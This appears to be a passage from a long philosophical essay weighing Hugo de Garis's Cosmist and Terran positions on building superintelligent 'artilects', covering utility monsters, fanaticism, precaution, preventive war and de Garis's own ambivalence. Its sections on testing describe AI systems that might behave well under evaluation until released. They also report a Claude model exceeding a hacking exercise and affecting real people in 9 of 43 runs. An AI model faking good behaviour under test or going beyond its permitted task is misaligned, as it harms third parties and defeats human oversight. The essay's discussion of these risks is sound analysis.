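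Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that such beings may be possible. They call these beings "super-beneficiaries", which Le Noac'h's *Super-beneficiaries* describes as a non-pejorative synonym for utility monsters. A digital mind could run much faster than a brain and so fit more experience into each year. Its designers might also give it more intense pleasures than evolution gave us. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't avoid the problem. On most reasonable views, a being that would benefit far more from a scarce resource has a stronger claim to it, so humans might be entitled to less even if nobody violated their rights.

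A fairly good version of the Cosmist argument relies only on speed and long life. Suppose an artilect is never happier than an ordinary contented person, but thinks a million times faster and survives for a billion years. If a faster mind has proportionally more experience, this artilect lives through $10^{15}$ subjective years, or about twelve trillion human lifetimes of eighty years. Someone who thinks eighty happy years are better than forty has at least some reason to think this life would contain more good than trillions of ours.

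But an artilect worth more than trillions of people could still be worth less than humanity, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone's descendants. If ten billion people were alive at any one time for the same billion years, they would live $10^{19}$ years in total, ten thousand times as many as the artilect. The Cosmist would need ten thousand of these artilects, or a much happier one, to make up for that loss.

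A Cosmist might rightly point out that an asteroid has room for far more than one mind, but a computer running $10^{18}$ human-like minds would be a huge population, not one hugely valuable individual. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises the same objection to Shulman and Bostrom, who define a super-beneficiary as an individual but then count the ease of creating digital minds as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries. Copying a mind can make the group outweigh humanity without making any member of it outweigh a person. The figure of $10^{30}$ lifetimes a second is ambiguous in the same way, because the artilect might simulate all those people, in which case the lives would be theirs, or spend the operations on something else, in which case nobody would be living those lives.

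Greater well-being for artilects also doesn't require anyone to die. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and the rest to humans. A utilitarian should find the third division almost as good as the second, and humans could still be very rich on their 0.01% if digital minds had made the economy large enough. The artilects' capacity for happiness might therefore be a reason to share the solar system with them. It is a reason to accept human extinction only if nobody can find a way to share and the artilects would have more happiness than all the people who would otherwise have lived.

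### Greater excellence

De Garis's interest in what artilects would achieve fits better with perfectionism, which holds that great achievements and highly developed abilities are good in themselves, even if they make no one happier. Nietzsche wrote that humanity's task was to keep producing great individuals, and John Rawls quoted the remark in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as an example of perfectionism at its most extreme. De Garis's Cosmists go further, since the great individuals they hope to produce need not be human.

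A story in Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) helps the Cosmists' case. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Haydn, who died at 77, or the life of an oyster that feels only faint pleasure but lives for as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose Haydn even if the oyster lived for millions of years. If they are right, some goods are so much better than others that no amount of the lesser can make up for the greater. The Cosmist can then suggest that humans compare to artilects as the oyster compares to Haydn. In that case no number of humans, not even a trillion trillion, could be worth one artilect.

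This argument works only if the gap between an artilect and Haydn is like the gap between Haydn and an oyster. It is easy to name goods that human lives have and an oyster's life lacks, such as friendship, understanding and music. The artilect might have more of these, but the story supports the Cosmist only if it would also have some good that human lives lack entirely. De Garis believes that it would, but he also believes that we are too stupid to know what that good is.

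The soul choosing between Haydn's life and an oyster's is also choosing for itself, and no oysters have to die for Haydn to live. Suppose Beethoven could have finished the Ninth Symphony only by letting a village of two hundred people die. Most people would want him to leave it unfinished, and they could want this while thinking it one of the best things anyone has ever made. A perfectionist might reply that two hundred lives are too many for one symphony but not for a billion better ones. That may be true, but the perfectionist then has to explain how to weigh achievements against lives, and we can't work that out from an artilect's number of operations per second.

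### Higher moral status

Someone could also hold that an artilect would matter more than a person even if both had the same amount at stake. Many people think this way about animals. They would spare a child a minute of pain before sparing a mouse the same pain, and they think killing a child is far worse than killing a mouse. If humans have a higher moral status than mice, artilects might have a higher one than humans.

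In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that some persons could have a higher moral status than others. He was discussing people who improve their own minds, but his argument also applies to artilects. He thought of personhood as a threshold that a being crosses by having certain abilities, such as being able to act on reasons and answer for what it does. Having more of those abilities doesn't raise its status. Rawls had used the example of a circle, where some points lie nearer the centre than others but all of them are equally inside. We already seem to think about one another this way, since we don't believe Einstein had a stronger right to life than his neighbours.

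Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013) that Buchanan's reply fails. If mental abilities explain why people have a higher moral status than mice, it is hard to see why still greater abilities could never raise that status further. Douglas accepted that ordinary humans might then lose some of their protection against being harmed for the sake of others, but he suggested that this need not make the overall distribution of protection worse, since the new beings would have more of it.

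Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, argued in *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013) that a being could have a higher moral status than persons. He reasoned that rocks have no status, mice have some and persons have more, so it would be surprising if the series stopped with us. We can't describe the ability that would put a being on the next level, but a mouse couldn't describe ours either. De Garis makes a very similar comparison with a mouse that cannot study general relativity. But Agar thinks that creating such beings would be wrong, because their needs could justify sacrificing ours and we have no obligation to create needs like that. If a possible artilect is not wronged by never existing, its high status would be a reason to protect it once it existed and also a reason not to build it.

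In *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009), the Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu asked what we would owe to godlike beings we had created. He was responding to Bernard Williams, who had defended our habit of siding with our own species. Savulescu argued that a being's species does not determine its moral status. If he is right, a Terran can't ignore an artilect's interests merely because it is not human. But this only supports giving artilects the same consideration as people with similar abilities. It doesn't show that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people.

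It is hard to prove that no status higher than ours is possible, and the example of the mouse makes Agar's view hard to dismiss. But the threshold view has a reason to stop at persons, who, unlike mice, can ask why anyone is harming them and are owed an answer. An artilect might reason far better than we do, but we would still be able to ask. Even if its status were higher, that would not tell us how many people it was worth, and people who rank humans above mice don't usually measure the difference by counting neurons.

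### Adding up lives

A Cosmist who says that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people has to add up the value of all those people and compare the sum with the value of the artilect. Many philosophers think morality doesn't always work by addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon described Jones, a technician stuck under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should help Jones at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has nearly as much to lose as he does.

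Scanlon's way of thinking seems to help the Terrans by stopping a great many small benefits from outweighing a human life, but it could also favour an existing artilect against any number of humans. The artilect's benefits would all belong to one being. If we compare individuals one at a time, each human stands to lose some decades of life, while the artilect might lose trillions of lifetimes. The Terrans' best answer is that an artilect has nothing to lose until somebody builds it. This would justify refusing to build artilects, but it would give humans little protection from one that already existed.

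Another way to limit the artilect's claim is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters less the better off its recipient already is. How much this limits the claim depends on how quickly benefits lose their importance. Suppose an ordinary life contains one unit of well-being and an artilect's life contains $10^{24}$. If the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being, the artilect counts as much as $10^{12}$ people, which is still more than the population of the earth. If value rises by roughly the same amount each time well-being doubles, so that a life with $w$ units has a value of $\log_2(1+w)$, the artilect counts as much as about 80 people.

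Under both formulas, the artilect would be much better off than we are and would count for more than a human being, but the weights they give it differ by a factor of more than ten billion. Most of us have never had to choose between the formulas, because no human is a million times as well off as another. So even if de Garis had measured an artilect's happiness correctly, the claim about its worth would still depend on a moral judgement that ordinary cases give us little help in making.

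### A chance of one in a hundred trillion

Suppose that the Cosmists are right about the price, and that one artilect is worth $10^{24}$ people. Suppose too that some project is certain to kill all ten billion people on earth and has only a small chance, $p$, of creating an artilect. The expected gain equals the loss when

$$p \times 10^{24} = 10^{10}, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 10^{-14}$$

That is one chance in a hundred trillion, about the chance of getting heads on 46 or 47 coin tosses in a row. If the odds are any better, someone who maximises expected value should go ahead with the project and kill everyone. Counting future people raises the break-even chance, but only to about one in eight million if ten billion people at a time would otherwise have lived on for a billion years.

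De Garis's Cosmists don't propose anything so extreme. They expect to succeed in building artilects, and they accept a risk to humanity rather than a certainty of killing it. But the bargain follows from the value they place on an artilect and an ordinary rule for deciding under uncertainty. If they find the bargain monstrous, they have to reject either that value or the rule.

Philosophers call conclusions like this "fanatical". *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows how hard they are to avoid. In its story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. But after 50,000 trades the person has a ticket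 for $10^{50{,}000}$ years of life, with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of getting any of them.

Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory of how to rank gambles has an unwelcome result here. Under a "reckless" theory, every trade in the series is worth making, so the person may swap a sure year for almost certain death. Under a "timid" theory, the person must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize to avoid a minute increase in risk. The only other way out is to accept that each trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

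Hayden Wilkinson defended the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). His main example resembles de Garis's dream. A donor can pay for bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a minuscule chance of allowing blissful minds to keep existing for an immensely long time. Wilkinson argued that the research is the better option if the possible future is good enough.

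One of his arguments is that a timid donor would need to know about the distant past. If additional happy lives add less and less value once there have been enough of them, the importance of future lives depends on how many happy lives there have already been. The donor would then have to study the well-being of the ancient Egyptians before choosing between bed nets and positronium. That seems absurd, since the donation can't affect them. So calling the Cosmist's bargain fanatical doesn't refute it, because the alternatives are strange as well.

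Even a fanatic has no clear reason to side with the Cosmists, though. An artilect capable of immense happiness might also be capable of immense suffering. Suppose a miserable artilect would be as bad as a happy one would be good. Then the project is worth ten billion lives only if the chance of a happy artilect exceeds the chance of a miserable one by at least one in a hundred trillion. Nobody can estimate either chance to fourteen decimal places, so the fanatic can't calculate which choice is better, even though a great deal is at stake.

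A fanatic could not be satisfied with artilects, either. De Garis imagines that artilects would have subatomic successors, which he calls "femtolects", with parts a million times smaller. A femtolect could fit $10^{18}$ times as many parts into the same space and signal between them a million times faster, so it would outperform an artilect of the same size by a factor of $10^{24}$. One femtolect would then be worth a trillion trillion artilects by the Cosmists' own method of assigning value. An artilect that accepted this method should be willing to risk every artilect in existence for a minute chance of creating a femtolect.

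A Cosmist might reply that this valuation needs only a small chance of being right. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an artilect is worth $10^{24}$ people, its expected worth is still $10^{15}$ people. But if a tiny chance is enough, whoever names the bigger number wins the argument. A Terran could suggest a one-in-a-billion chance that each human being is worth $10^{50}$ artilects, perhaps because humans have souls and machines do not.

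Wilkinson's thesis is also about which of two options is better, and many people think it can be wrong to bring about the better outcome. A surgeon shouldn't kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Someone who agreed with the Cosmists about an artilect's worth could still think that they had no right to sacrifice people for it without their consent.

### If the artilect is not conscious

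De Garis mostly writes as if artilects would be conscious. In the draft, he allows that the physicist Roger Penrose may be right that a conscious machine would need more than computing power. But he argues that nature already makes conscious beings by assembling molecules, so science should eventually be able to do the same by copying the way an embryo grows. This is a reasonable argument that people could someday build a conscious machine. It is weaker support for the claim that an asteroid-sized artilect would be conscious, because such an artilect would have redesigned itself many times in ways no human could follow. It might have discarded whatever made the first models conscious, and we would have no obvious way to find out.

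If an artilect felt nothing, it could not be happy, and its speed and lifespan would add nothing to the total happiness in the universe. Some philosophers think that a being can benefit from getting what it wants even if it feels nothing, and they might still attribute some well-being or moral status to an unconscious artilect. On the more common view that well-being requires experience, an unconscious artilect could not be a utility monster, and replacing humanity with it would be a complete loss.

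Doubt about whether artilects would be conscious does little to sway a fanatic. A 50% chance that the artilect feels nothing only halves its expected value, and half of $10^{24}$ is still far more than ten billion. But for anyone who rejects either fanaticism or the $10^{24}$ figure, a serious chance that artilects would feel nothing is a strong reason not to risk humanity to build them.

The argument from excellence is weakened least if artilects are unconscious, because an unconscious artilect could still prove theorems and make beautiful things. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than a filthy one even if nobody ever saw either. But he thought unseen beauty had negligible value compared with somebody's appreciation of it. If he was right, an unconscious artilect's works would be worth very little without an audience,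 and exterminating humanity would remove the most likely one.

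## The Terran case for accepting no risk of extinction

Terrans refuse to accept any risk of human extinction to build an artilect, so they don't need to work out what one is worth. In the 2001 draft, de Garis writes that they will treat human survival as "non-negotiable". He imagines their horror when the Cosmists begin to discuss how improbable extinction must be for the risk to be "acceptable". To a Terran, this is gambling with a species that has composed symphonies and been to the moon.

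De Garis gives the Terrans five arguments, and two of them describe revulsion more than danger. One is the inborn fear of the unfamiliar, and his Terrans say it hardly matters whether this fear is well founded. If billions of people are afraid of their household robots, their lives are worse, and a ban would relieve them. The other is the same horror, felt at Cyborgs. De Garis imagines a mother who adds artilect material no bigger than a grain of sugar to her newborn's brain. She would in effect have "killed" her baby, because the child would spend only about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts.

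Fear on that scale is a real harm, and a government could reasonably take it into account. But it is a poor reason for a permanent ban, let alone violence. Frightened majorities have often wanted to get rid of harmless minorities, and de Garis himself suggests that the same instinct may play a part in racism. The fear deserves much more weight if the machines might kill everyone, so the Terrans have to show that the danger is real.

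### Minds that nobody designed

De Garis thinks Cosmists will find it very difficult to refute the argument from unpredictability, which comes from his own way of building circuits. No engineer could set each of the quadrillion connections in a brain by hand, so he expects brain builders to depend on "evolutionary engineering", the cycle of random mutation, testing and selection that he used to make his stick legs walk.

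An engineer who works this way needs only a score for each design. Since nobody has to know how a circuit works, it can be more complicated than anything a human could design. De Garis calls this "complexity independence" and considers it the great advantage of the method, but it is also the basis of the Terrans' argument. He usually doesn't try to find out how his own evolved modules work. He thinks a patient person could trace a single module step by step, but would learn little that helped design the next one. An artificial brain combines thousands of these modules, and their interactions are even harder to follow.

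Artilects would then keep evolving parts of themselves at electronic speed, until even they might not understand their own behaviour. Even if a builder managed to wire in some respect for humanity, a later mutation might remove it. De Garis concludes that nobody could tell from an artilect's circuits how it would treat people, so nobody could calculate the chance that it would turn on them.

Cosmists may answer that engineers can test what they don't understand. The Terrans reply that once a machine is as intelligent as a human, testing it is itself dangerous, because it might leap far beyond its testers' control during the test.

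In this argument, the step from not understanding a mind to not being able to predict it is rather hasty. Dog breeders produced gentle dogs without knowing any genetics, and people predict what their friends will do without tracing any neurons. Deep Blue's programmers could not say what move it would play next, but they could be confident that it would beat nearly anyone. Similarly, an artilect might be reliably kind even if people could not follow its thinking in detail.

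The Terrans therefore need a reason to think that good behaviour in a test wouldn't continue afterwards, and they have a fairly good one. Unlike a dog, which can't work out that its breeder is deciding whether to keep it, an artilect could work out what its testers were doing and behave well until they released it, whatever it really wanted. The selection process would favour such machines over ones that misbehaved openly, since it measures only performance during the test.

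### Machines that developers train

Developers train today's leading AI systems by gradient descent rather than evolution. They calculate how a small change to each adjustable number in a network would affect its errors, then change all the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. This is far more efficient than random mutation, and developers can inspect every number in the finished network and run experiments on it. De Garis was wrong to think that only evolution could produce networks of great complexity. But developers still specify a score and let training find an internal mechanism that nobody designed to achieve it. The Terrans' argument doesn't require the changes to be random, so most of it still applies to these systems.

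How far it carries over depends on how well developers can rule out misalignment, meaning that a model has goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's Claude models. Anthropic argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, but warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

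Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This helps the Terran case a good deal, because reassurance based on the models' limited capabilities will no longer hold as they improve. The review doesn't show that developers could never rule out misalignment, because it was fairly brief and relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

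The Terran warning about tests has some support too. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave a Claude model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off and a deliberate internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The harm was nowhere near a catastrophe, and the institute reported the incident and no longer enables internet access by default. Terrans fear a mistake that would leave nobody alive to learn from it and make such changes.

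### A risk that nobody can calculate

The Terrans say that nobody can call the risk acceptable without being able to put a number on it. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project faced a similar question, because some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton had been prepared to stop if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that meant about 7,000 expected deaths. A Terran would think Compton's limit far too high, but the physicists could at least compare it with a calculation based on known physics.

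Nobody can yet do such a calculation for a mind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to seize control. She added that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months.

An unknown risk could be tiny, and de Garis allows that the chance of artilects exterminating people may be remote. So the Terrans need a rule about who has the burden of proof. In medicine, a drug company must show that a drug is reasonably safe before selling it, rather than patients having to show that it is dangerous. If the same rule applied to artilects, the Cosmists would have to show that artilects were reasonably safe before building any.

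This is a strong argument for waiting, but a weak one for a permanent ban. Regulators approve drugs that have some risk, and the Cosmists might eventually produce good evidence that a particular design was safe. De Garis's Terrans would reject that evidence because they say that only zero risk is acceptable, so artilects must never exist. Even artilects that had treated people well for years would not satisfy them, because such machines might still turn on humanity.

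### The demand for zero risk

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known objection to judging choices only by their worst outcomes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagined someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago. Taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash. A person who always avoided the worst outcome would have to stay in New York, which seems absurd.

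The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a more limited version of the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), developing an idea of Rawls's. Gardiner argued that people can reasonably choose to avoid the worst outcome when they can't assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway, and face an unacceptable outcome if they gamble. This version suits the Terrans well because they can't calculate the risk, regard extinction as unacceptable, and could keep useful machines such as cleaning robots without building artilects. A parent whose child had a disease that only an artilect could cure might care a lot about the extra gains, but a Terran could still reasonably refuse the gamble on behalf of everyone else.

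This defence works only if refusing artilects is reasonably safe. If refusing means fighting the Cosmists, the worst outcome is a war that kills billions and ends with the Cosmists building artilects anyway. De Garis's Terrans would still prefer that war, in which he gives them at least a "50-50 chance", to a war against artilects. That preference may be sensible, but people who hold it are comparing two risks and choosing the smaller.

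The comparison doesn't always favour war. Suppose there are ten billion people, the war kills five billion of them, and the Terrans have an even chance of winning. If they lose, the Cosmists build artilects, which kill everyone left with probability $e$. If nobody fights, the Cosmists build the same artilects, and the expected number of deaths is $10e$ billion. With a war it is $5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5e$ billion. War is therefore expected to save lives only if

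$$10e > 5 + 2.5e, \quad \text{so} \quad e > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A Terran who counts only people alive today should fight only if artilects would be at least twice as likely to exterminate humanity as to spare it. De Garis's Terrans can't claim to know that the risk is that high, because they insist that nobody can estimate it.

A Terran who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse than a war with survivors might fight over a much smaller risk. But the war itself might cause extinction. De Garis imagines weapons such as self-copying machines that eat all the plants, or artificial plagues that destroy human brains. If the Terrans have an even chance of winning, fighting halves the risk from artilects. When that risk is small, war makes extinction more likely overall if its own chance of ending humanity is more than about half the original risk from artilects.

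Winning wouldn't reduce the risk to zero either. De Garis expects new Cosmists to take up the goal again after each defeat and keep fighting until they win. With even odds each time, the Terrans would have only one chance in eight of winning three wars in a row. A peaceful ban might also fail, particularly if nanotechnology allowed a person to build an artilect in a basement. No policy de Garis describes would eliminate the risk, but Terrans can reasonably look for the policy that leaves the least risk with sacrifices people can bear.

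### Risk without consent

The Terrans also have a complaint that doesn't depend on demanding zero risk. De Garis has them call the Cosmists arrogant and inconsiderate, because people who build artilects gamble with other people's lives as well as their own. Moving the experiments to a distant planet wouldn't solve the problem, since the artilects could come back.

People now say something similar about AI companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton wrote that these companies are "on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society". He thought competition was pushing every leading company to spend too little on safety and that much more preparation was necessary, but he did not demand that the risk be zero.

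It can't always be wrong to endanger people without their consent, because everyone who drives a car does it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and may drive too.

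Artilects would fail this test if the Cosmists built them for the reasons de Garis gives. A Terran who would rather stay alive gains nothing from the big picture, and Terrans don't want permission to build dangerous artilects of their own in return. Cosmists could strengthen their case by showing that artilects would probably cure diseases or prevent other disasters, but that case would rest on benefits to humans, and they would have to show that safer machines couldn't provide them. Even a majority vote in favour wouldn't entirely answer the complaint, since those who voted against it would face the same danger as everyone else.

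This seems to be the best of the Terran arguments. It applies as long as the risk is more than trivial, even without an exact estimate, and even if an artilect would be worth more than all of humanity.

But a Terran war would also endanger people who never agreed to it. The billions of dead would include children, undecided people, and Terrans who opposed artilects but didn't want to fight over them. A war would also certainly kill people, whereas the Cosmists' experiment might harm nobody.

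### From self-defence to a first strike

De Garis has the Terrans justify violence as self-defence. They argue that a jury would sympathise with someone who shot a burglar who was killing the family, and that a government would send troops against a dictator who was killing its citizens. He also mentions Stalin, who accepted about 100,000 dead or injured soldiers for each major city his army took on the way to Berlin. In his 2008 paper, de Garis writes that Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than lose billions of human beings. But the burglar, the dictator and the Nazis had already started killing, while the Cosmists would not have killed anyone, and most would probably never go near an artilect.

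In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished pre-emptive attacks, against an enemy about to strike, from preventive wars, against a rival who might become dangerous later. He accepted a first strike if the enemy clearly intended to do harm and was actively preparing for it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met this standard.

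Cosmists building an artilect would be making active preparations, and waiting might well be dangerous. They would be reckless, which is a serious wrong, but they would not intend to harm anyone. The Terrans would intend to kill Cosmists and would be preparing to do it, so by Walzer's standard the Cosmists might have the better claim to strike first.

McMahan thinks the rules of war should depend more on what each person has done. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argued that people who are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm can become liable to defensive killing, even if they don't intend the harm. Being liable means that killing them would not wrong them. In one of his examples, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he chose to drive and knew that driving carries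 a small risk.

Many philosophers find this too harsh on the driver, but a scientist about to switch on an artilect would be much more responsible than he is, because she would have knowingly accepted a risk to everyone alive. If the artilect was likely to exterminate humanity and killing her was the only way to stop it, McMahan's account would probably permit the killing, and so would most people.

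That would justify killing very few Cosmists. Most Cosmists only want artilects built, and wanting this does not in itself threaten anyone. A retired teacher who voted for a Cosmist party would have made almost no difference to the danger. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), McMahan identified this as a central problem for preventive wars, whose victims may not yet have done anything to make themselves liable. The Terrans' purge in the 2008 paper would also kill Cyborgs, some of whom would only have added machine parts to their own brains.

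Killing millions of people would not be necessary either. In the draft, de Garis says that a few hundred dedicated experts could build artilects. If so, the Terrans should try to find those experts, arrest them and take away their equipment. Millions of sympathisers might supply new experts, but a massacre might not prevent that for long, because de Garis expects younger Cosmists to replace the dead ones and to hate the Terrans even more.

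The remaining test is proportionality, which compares the harm a strike would do with the harm it would prevent. The Terran case is strongest if a strike that killed five million people would certainly prevent artilects and would not provoke a war. On those assumptions, the strike would save lives in expectation if artilects had more than a one in 2,000 chance of killing ten billion people. But most of the five million would not be liable, and McMahan holds that killing people who are not liable needs a much stronger justification than killing people who are.

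The Terrans would also struggle to show that the risk was as high as one in 2,000. They tell the Cosmists that nobody can calculate the risk, and if that is true, nobody can show that millions of deaths are a proportionate response to it. The Terrans could fairly leave the burden of proof with the Cosmists while only the Cosmists were endangering others, but they have to prove their own case once they propose to kill people.

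### The closing window

The Terrans will reply that they can't wait for proof, because de Garis's "first strike" has to come before the machines are too strong to fight. The British scholar David Collingridge described a milder version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, control has become difficult, and with artilects it might be impossible.

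A case imagined by the American legal scholar Paul Robinson is a good argument that people may sometimes use force before a threat is imminent. A kidnapper announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week. Every morning he brings food, which gives the prisoner a chance to kill him and escape. Few people would say that the prisoner has to wait until the last day. Imminence matters largely because it usually shows that no gentler option is left, and the prisoner has no gentler option even on the first morning.

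The Terrans would have gentler options while the window was open, such as passing laws, inspecting laboratories and controlling the sale of specialised equipment. De Garis expects almost every country to adopt Terran policies eventually. In the 2008 paper he has the Terrans seize control of a world government before they begin their purge, and a group powerful enough to do that could surely close laboratories instead. The closing window is therefore a reason to act early, when peaceful methods are most likely to work, but it gives little support to killing people early.

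De Garis would answer that the Cosmists might escape the inspectors by hiding on an asteroid. Suppose the Terrans found them there when an artilect was nearly finished and only a missile could reach it in time. Several hundred people might live on the asteroid, including some who had taken no part in the work. Walzer allowed that a country may sometimes kill innocent people in a "supreme emergency", such as the one Britain faced early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombing German cities seemed the only way to prevent it. Human extinction would be even worse than a Nazi victory.

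But Walzer required the danger to be imminent as well as terrible, and the Terrans might not know how far the secret work had gone or what the artilect would do. De Garis also expects the colony to have weapons that could kill billions of people on Earth. Firing the missile would be justified only if the Terrans had good reason to think the artilect was a greater danger than the colony's retaliation.

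## De Garis's divided answer and how other people vote

De Garis tried to argue for the Terrans as passionately as for the Cosmists, and he found both cases so strong that he has never been comfortable with either. He came to believe that most people are as torn as he is, because his audiences kept splitting almost evenly when he asked them to vote.

### From the fence to Cosmism

De Garis took no side for about ten years. He began raising the question in 1989, when he laid out rival scenarios for the rise of artilects in *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) and called for a world conference to debate them. In his talks he made a case for each side and reached no conclusion, until his friends called him a hypocrite for expecting humanity to choose when he would not. In the 2001 draft, he admits that this was fair, and so he chose Cosmism. But choosing the Terrans would have answered his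 friends equally well, and he mentions no new argument for choosing Cosmism. He writes only that the more he thinks about the long-term significance of artilects, the more of a Cosmist he feels.

De Garis had chosen a side by the summer of 1999. An old Wikipedia article, *Hugo de Garis*, quotes him in that August's *New York Times Magazine* saying that creating these machines was "human destiny" and that people should not stand in the way. It also cites an account of a debate in Zurich the following March. The account's headline describes de Garis, "Cosmist", firing the first shot of the artilect war at the British engineer Kevin Warwick, "Terran". Terran was an odd label for Warwick, who had already had a computer chip implanted under the skin of his arm.

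De Garis writes in the 2001 draft that "publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist", which is surprising because he had already declared his Cosmism to a magazine and was now declaring it in a book. By "publicly" he seems to mean that he is raising the alarm, whereas a complete Cosmist would keep working and stay quiet about the risks. He wants people to be able to stop the Cosmists if a majority decides to. But this is an argument for letting humanity choose, and the Terrans think nobody may ever build artilects, whatever the majority wants. In the same draft he hopes that millions of people will come to share the Cosmist dream.

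His description of his feelings is more convincing than the labels. In one chapter he is a Cosmist in his heart. In another, his head marvels at what artilects could do while his heart is horrified. He has a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants as vermin, and it wakes him even though he is a heavy sleeper. He would be proud to be remembered as the "father of the artificial brain", but the thought of being the "father of gigadeath" horrifies him. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he lived for years with the effect of that on his wife.

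He said much the same in later years. In the 2008 paper, de Garis counts himself among the people who are "highly ambivalent" about building artilects. According to IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), he argued against the nanotechnology advocate J. Storrs Hall that godlike machines would lead to the worst war in history. He could expect such a war and still want the machines, so this doesn't mean he had joined the Terrans. When an interviewer for Vice asked about his own artificial brain while he was working at Xiamen, he replied that it would be "tragic" for humanity to freeze its development at the present level. He added that artilects might wipe people out inadvertently, for example by getting rid of oxygen because it was bad for their circuits.

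In June 2026, after Hugo de Garis spoke with Roman Yampolskiy for ninety minutes, the Lifeboat Foundation reported that de Garis "personally remains torn" between the grandeur of superintelligent machines and their danger. His view had hardly changed in 25 years, despite enormous changes in AI.

### The charge of hypocrisy

After de Garis chose a side, he faced a different charge of hypocrisy. Critics asked why he was helping to build artilects if he was so worried about them. In the 2001 draft, he prints a newsletter item that calls him a "technoquack" and mocks him for warning of a war that he was going to set in motion himself, while he looked for a Hollywood agent to sell the story.

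He answers that he continues his research because he is a Cosmist, and that he warns of its danger because brain builders see it decades before anyone else. He also thinks the research would go on without him. Stopping it would take a police state that could search private homes, and a political movement strong enough to overcome the economic and military interests behind it.

The first answer is that de Garis isn't a hypocrite in the narrow sense, someone who demands from others what he doesn't do himself, because he doesn't tell other brain builders to stop. He is more like a politician who calls a referendum and admits how she will vote. He also publicly disclosed a conflict of interest that he could have hidden.

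De Garis deserves less credit for his reply to a former reporter who wrote to warn him that too many horror stories might lead to a ban on his research. He called this good advice. He said that he bends like a reed so that his work can continue, and that if public opinion became too negative he would "perhaps" tone down his warnings. But if the public turned against artilects after hearing his warnings, it would be making the choice he says it should be free to make. His duty to warn people can't be very strong if he might tone down his warnings for that reason.

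The argument that others would do the work anyway is familiar. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone keener, who will develop the weapons faster. Someone who cares only about consequences should probably tell George to accept. De Garis can't make quite the same defence, because he was keen to do the work. He wanted to make his artificial brains as smart as possible and was designing a second machine a thousand times more powerful than the first.

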